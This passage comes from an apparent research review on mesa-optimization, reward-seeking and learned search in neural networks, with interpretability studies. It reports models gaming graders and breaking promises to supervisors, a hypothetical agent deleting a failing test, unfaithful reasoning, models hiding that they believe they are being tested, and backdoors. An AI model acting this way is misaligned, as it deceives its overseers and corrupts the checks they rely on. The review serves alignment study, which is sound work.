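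| Trip | Available flight | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost 7, no stops, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| 2 | Cost 8, no stops, night (chosen) | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | Cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | Cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight that Alice chose each time, because her dislike of stops outweighs everything else. Now suppose she can choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 5 and a night flight that costs 9. Her own weights give them scores of −5 and −12, so she would take the day flight. The assistant's weights give them scores of 5 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight.

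The assistant compares its options using an explicit objective, so it fits the 2019 account of an optimizer, although its programmers built in the comparison. Shah and colleagues also discuss a case without search, an image classifier. Its makers deliberately trained it to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf was in snow, and it learned to answer "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. Hubinger and colleagues had said that image classifiers generally don't optimize anything. The assistant and the classifier both go wrong because their training data fit more than one rule and they learned an unintended one.

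The classifier is hardly dangerous, however. Shah and colleagues' imagined catastrophe involves an AI programmer that has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code. It works out that it could do this more often by hacking into financial systems and bribing people. This scenario depends on planning, which their definition doesn't mention.

### Variety in training and the pursuit of reward

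More varied training fixed the CoinRun agent and helped in other cases. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields they could pick up for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields long after it had destroyed the monsters. Agents trained on 100-step episodes sometimes had no monsters left, and they learned to switch to apples. But this approach requires developers to guess in advance which features of the world will change.

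Recent work on language models suggests a proxy goal that varied training may not remove. In *reward-seeking*, a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor that they would not use a certain tool, and also had to complete a task that required it.

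A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar trend, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, when the disagreement was about something harmless such as single or double quotation marks, though the evidence was mixed on some evaluations. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed comparatively little.

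This may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum contributor vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

These experiments change what a model believes and measure what it then does, so they test more than outward behaviour, but they don't settle whether the model searches. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they picked by hand, the late version considers admitting that it can't finish the task, reasons that the grader's tests would then fail, and decides to make the promise and break it. That looks like a small search over plans. But their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can also cheat out of narrow habit, for instance by always adding a line that skips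 difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. Such a model would be much like a switch-case agent.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework which predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. Suppose a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, each with its own trick. Training strengthens each trick only on its own kind of task, but every task can strengthen the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards and doing that. With enough variety, such reasoning can win out over the separate tricks, even if the model rarely uses it at the start.

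This is compatible with CoinRun, where variety also favoured the strategy that worked in every level, which happened to be going to the coin. Moving the coin in a few levels helped because running right no longer earned the reward there. Developers can't use the same method against reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one get the same score whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. If the grader rewards something else, training favours the reward-seeker.

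## Whether capable networks search internally

Variety in training is also relevant to whether a system could cause a catastrophe without a misaligned search. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the more varied a system's tasks are, the more it gains from doing its own searching. If so, most systems capable enough to be dangerous will search, and Barnett's lander, which does not search, will be an unusual case.

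### Why training might produce search

Their argument starts from the idea that good performance takes a certain amount of selecting. They measure it in bits, with one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training can do the selecting in advance by tuning heuristics, or the trained model can do it at the moment of acting. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits to spend, and producing a model that can do x bits of search costs f(x) of them. Training must spread the rest over all N instances, whereas the model can devote its whole search to the instance in front of it. Each instance therefore gets

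```
(P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

As a made-up example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 20x. With 10 instances, a model that doesn't search gets 100 bits per instance, and a model that does 10 bits of search gets 90. With 100 instances, the model that searches does better, getting 18 bits per instance instead of 10.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its weakest assumption is that every instance needs a completely distinct policy. In the game of keys and chests, "go to the nearest key" works in almost any layout, so tuning that rule improves performance across those layouts. Search has the advantage only in instances where no such shared rule works.

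Hubinger and colleagues also argued that training's tendency to favour simple models could lead to search, because a search algorithm is a short description of a long policy. Listing every turn in one long maze takes more space than describing a general method for solving mazes, so a strong enough preference for short programs might produce a general maze-solver even if training contained only one maze. A preference for fast programs would have the opposite effect, because applying a ready-made rule is quicker than working out an answer. They also expected memory to favour search, since a network that can store intermediate results has longer to compute. They thought a network trained to play chess well without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

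John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, defended the compactness argument against people who found search too wasteful. Wentworth thought they were picturing a process that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks for a gap in their calendar, then picks a store near where they will be at that time. Wentworth defined general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan that does well on it.

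Such a search can make its own heuristics by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line, so straight-line distance can help the search choose which corridor to try first. The search can also split a problem into smaller ones and call itself to solve each. To do this it has to accept new goals, which is why Wentworth expected learned search to be retargetable, meaning it would pursue a different goal if given one.

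Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search, wrote under Wentworth's post that it had moved him substantially towards expecting such search. But he still thought the advantage of recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly on their own results. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, pass each input through their layers once. Vendrov also argued that training favours parameters with a small sum of squares rather than short programs, and that these are different kinds of simplicity. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had some mathematics hinting that the two might be roughly equivalent, which Vendrov said could change his mind if it held.

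Wentworth's definition of search is broader than the 2019 definition. The commenter Oliver Sourbut observed that it seems to cover solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix, which gives the best answer without comparing alternatives. So even if training favours what Wentworth calls search, the trained network need not compare alternatives.

### The cost of search

A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, and choose the best, but then most of the work is in generating those plans rather than others. Rohin Shah made this argument in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, an earlier post in which Wentworth proposed aligning an AI system by finding its internal search and giving it a better goal. Shah expected training to select strongly for efficient computation, and therefore for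 heuristics.

Wentworth answered that good heuristics depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps with planning almost any journey. Another commenter gave the counterexample of Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on specialized heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Someone who wanted Stockfish to have as many pawns as possible would have to replace most of those heuristics. Chess seems to support the commenter's view, while road travel seems to support Wentworth's. It's not obvious whether running a company or writing software is more like chess or road travel in this respect.

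Shah then asked whether Wentworth had in mind a single search that always serves one goal, or a system in which some other part formulates subgoals and passes them to a search subroutine. Wentworth meant roughly the latter. Shah replied that, as he understood the term, such a system was not a mesa-optimizer, because it was unclear what its mesa-objective would be. Wentworth's argument for search had led him to what is essentially Barnett's switch-case agent with subroutines that search.

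Wentworth proposed retargeting only the outermost call, which starts all the others. Shah found this plausible for such a design, but he still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a minor role. Wentworth's proposal would not help with an agent whose outermost layer is a list of situations and responses, because that layer does not take a goal as input.

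### Lookup tables and controllers

The researcher Adam Gleave raised the case of a table that stores what a searching system does in every possible situation. The table has a completely different internal structure, but it behaves exactly like the original and would do the same harm. Yet Hubinger and colleagues hold that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

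A lookup table filled in with a search's outputs could behave dangerously without searching, so search isn't logically necessary for dangerous behaviour. But this example gives little reason to expect such behaviour without search. Chess alone has more than 10^40 possible positions, too many for any table to store, and somebody would have to run the search to fill the table in. A table learned from training data would also have no entries for new situations, where malign generalization occurs.

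In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski proposed dropping search from the definition. Demski's "mesa-controller" is any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether by planning, correcting itself like a thermostat or running memorized strategies. Demski argued that a controller and a searcher are equally concerning if they are equally effective. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are easier to guard against, but that is no reason to leave them out of the problem.

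Demski also thought that no clear line separates the two. At one end of the range, brute-force search tries huge numbers of possibilities. Newton's method finds the solution to an equation by improving a guess a few times, and calculus can often give it with no repetition. Memorized answers are at the other end. *Searching for Search*, another forum post, similarly concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

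The wider definition may be too wide. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that it includes any highly competent policy, and Demski accepted that it should exclude entirely short-sighted systems, such as one that answers each question well without trying to steer the world. Demski also considered why people worry less about controllers. It is hard to see why a network would memorize effective strategies for an objective it was not trained on. One answer, from the experiments with coins and keys, is that training rewarded those strategies because they also served the intended objective. This explains how a network acquires misdirected skills that it has practised, but not how a network without search could find a new way around safeguards that it never encountered in training.

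### What researchers have found inside networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and colleagues, including Alex Turner, studied one of the maze-solving networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block at the upper right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes steered the mouse to it and sometimes to the upper-right corner. The researchers found eleven channels, or grids of internal activations, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these activations, they could steer the mouse towards a place they chose, though not reliably.

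So this network is partly retargetable, as Wentworth expected of search, but nobody has shown that it searches. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. Straight-line distance through walls would be irrelevant to a planner. The evidence fits a network in which several attractions compete to control the mouse, and such a network is more like the lander than a mesa-optimizer.

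The best evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung, Anwar and colleagues studied a recurrent network with no built-in planner. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would later push a box off each square. The probes revealed whole routes before the agent had moved. When the researchers wrote a different route into the activations, the agent tended to follow it. The agent also solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, and it began to benefit from this time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

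Taufeeque, Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso worked out part of the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). The network they studied extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets an alternative grow. This is more than look-ahead, since the network develops alternatives and abandons the ones that fail. It is harder to decide whether the network has an explicit objective. The targets serve as starting points for routes, and the account includes no separate component that scores finished plans. Under the 2019 definition the network is a borderline case, though Hubinger and colleagues could fairly say that they expected search to appear in exactly this setting, a recurrent network facing endless new puzzles.

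Chess gives a more direct test of their predictions. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang, Medapati and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans without an external search algorithm. This shows that playing at that level doesn't require a programmed search, but the network could have learned to search internally.

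Jenner, Kapur, Georgiev and colleagues looked inside a different chess transformer, the one that proposes moves for the program Leela Chess Zero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions with a single best line of play. The researchers also replaced activations on particular squares with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing them on squares that mattered only for the later move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of its present move. This establishes look-ahead along one line. Cruz, in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), found signs that the same network considers several lines and uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions.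 Neither result shows a tree search that scores each branch.

For language models the evidence is weaker. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So the model had more than one candidate and wrote towards the stronger, which is look-ahead. But association alone could have activated the candidates, with the most active one then used, and the researchers didn't find a step that evaluated them.

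Arithmetic looks much more like a bundle of rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov identified neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and make matching answers more likely. Combinations of these rules explained most of the models' accuracy. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found that when Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that it ended in 5. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one.

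Heuristics can combine to produce a real skill such as addition, but adding two numbers doesn't require choosing between plans. The studies suggest that training produces something like search when hasty moves hurt performance and the network has time to compute, and produces rules otherwise. However, the studies cover only games, couplets and sums, and nobody has traced how a large model decides what to do over a day's work.

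### Search in written reasoning

A language model can search by writing down a possible plan, reading it back, criticizing it and writing another, so the search need not happen within a single pass through its layers. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built a program around this idea and tested it with GPT-4 on a puzzle in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 74% when the program had it propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. The program ran the search over written partial solutions, and the model supplied the proposals and ratings.

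Reasoning models do this without a program to direct them. DeepSeek (2025) reported that its R1-Zero model learned through reinforcement learning alone to re-examine its steps and try other approaches. This largely removes Vendrov's reservation about transformers, because a transformer that reads its own output runs the same layers again on its own results. The text it writes also provides the memory that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour search. So the most capable current systems can search, whatever happens in a single pass. An argument that catastrophe is possible with no search anywhere is therefore about systems that developers have little reason to build.

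Even if a model searches, its misalignment may lie outside the search. For example, a coding agent's users might want working software. When a test fails, the agent writes that its goal is to get rid of the failure, compares three ways of doing so, and deletes the test because that is quickest. As with the demolition agent, the fault lies in what started the search, which could have been a learned reflex to write down that goal on seeing a failed test.

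The agent might also state the right goal but never think of the honest solution, or think of it and rate it unfairly low. Shah's remark about which plans a system generates applies to the first case, and no one would find that problem by inspecting the stated goal. An unfair rating looks like the misaligned search Hubinger had in mind, even if the objective behind it appears nowhere in the text. This makes the late version of o3 that planned to break its promise hard to classify. It compared its options by what the grader would reward, so its search served a bad end, but the transcript doesn't show why the model brought up the grader.

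Written reasoning also may not include everything that affected the choice. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one. The text may also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models go back to comparing options inside the network, developers will need other ways to observe it.

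### How much of a network researchers can read

Wentworth's plan would need tools that can identify a search process and its goal. Such tools don't yet exist for large models. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their method for tracing computations gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms in a network, has since moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

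Researchers have made faster progress in reading what a model represents at a given moment. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Because the training directly rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because models may put less of their thinking into words.

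These tools could show that a model is processing information about its grader without showing whether it is running a search. For the lander's problem, the first may be more useful to know. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of modified models with those of the originals. Some of the modified models had backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input, much as red ground triggers the lander's steering. An auditor could use the neurons to help find the hidden behaviour without first looking for an objective. But the auditor had the original model for comparison, and a developer whose model has learned a bad rule in ordinary training may have no clean version.

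Some researchers expect a complete account to become easier to achieve. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that flaws in an old image network misled earlier researchers. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of them were. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would be only a start. The Sokoban researchers had to work out how the channels acted on one another before they could see that the network was abandoning one route for another.
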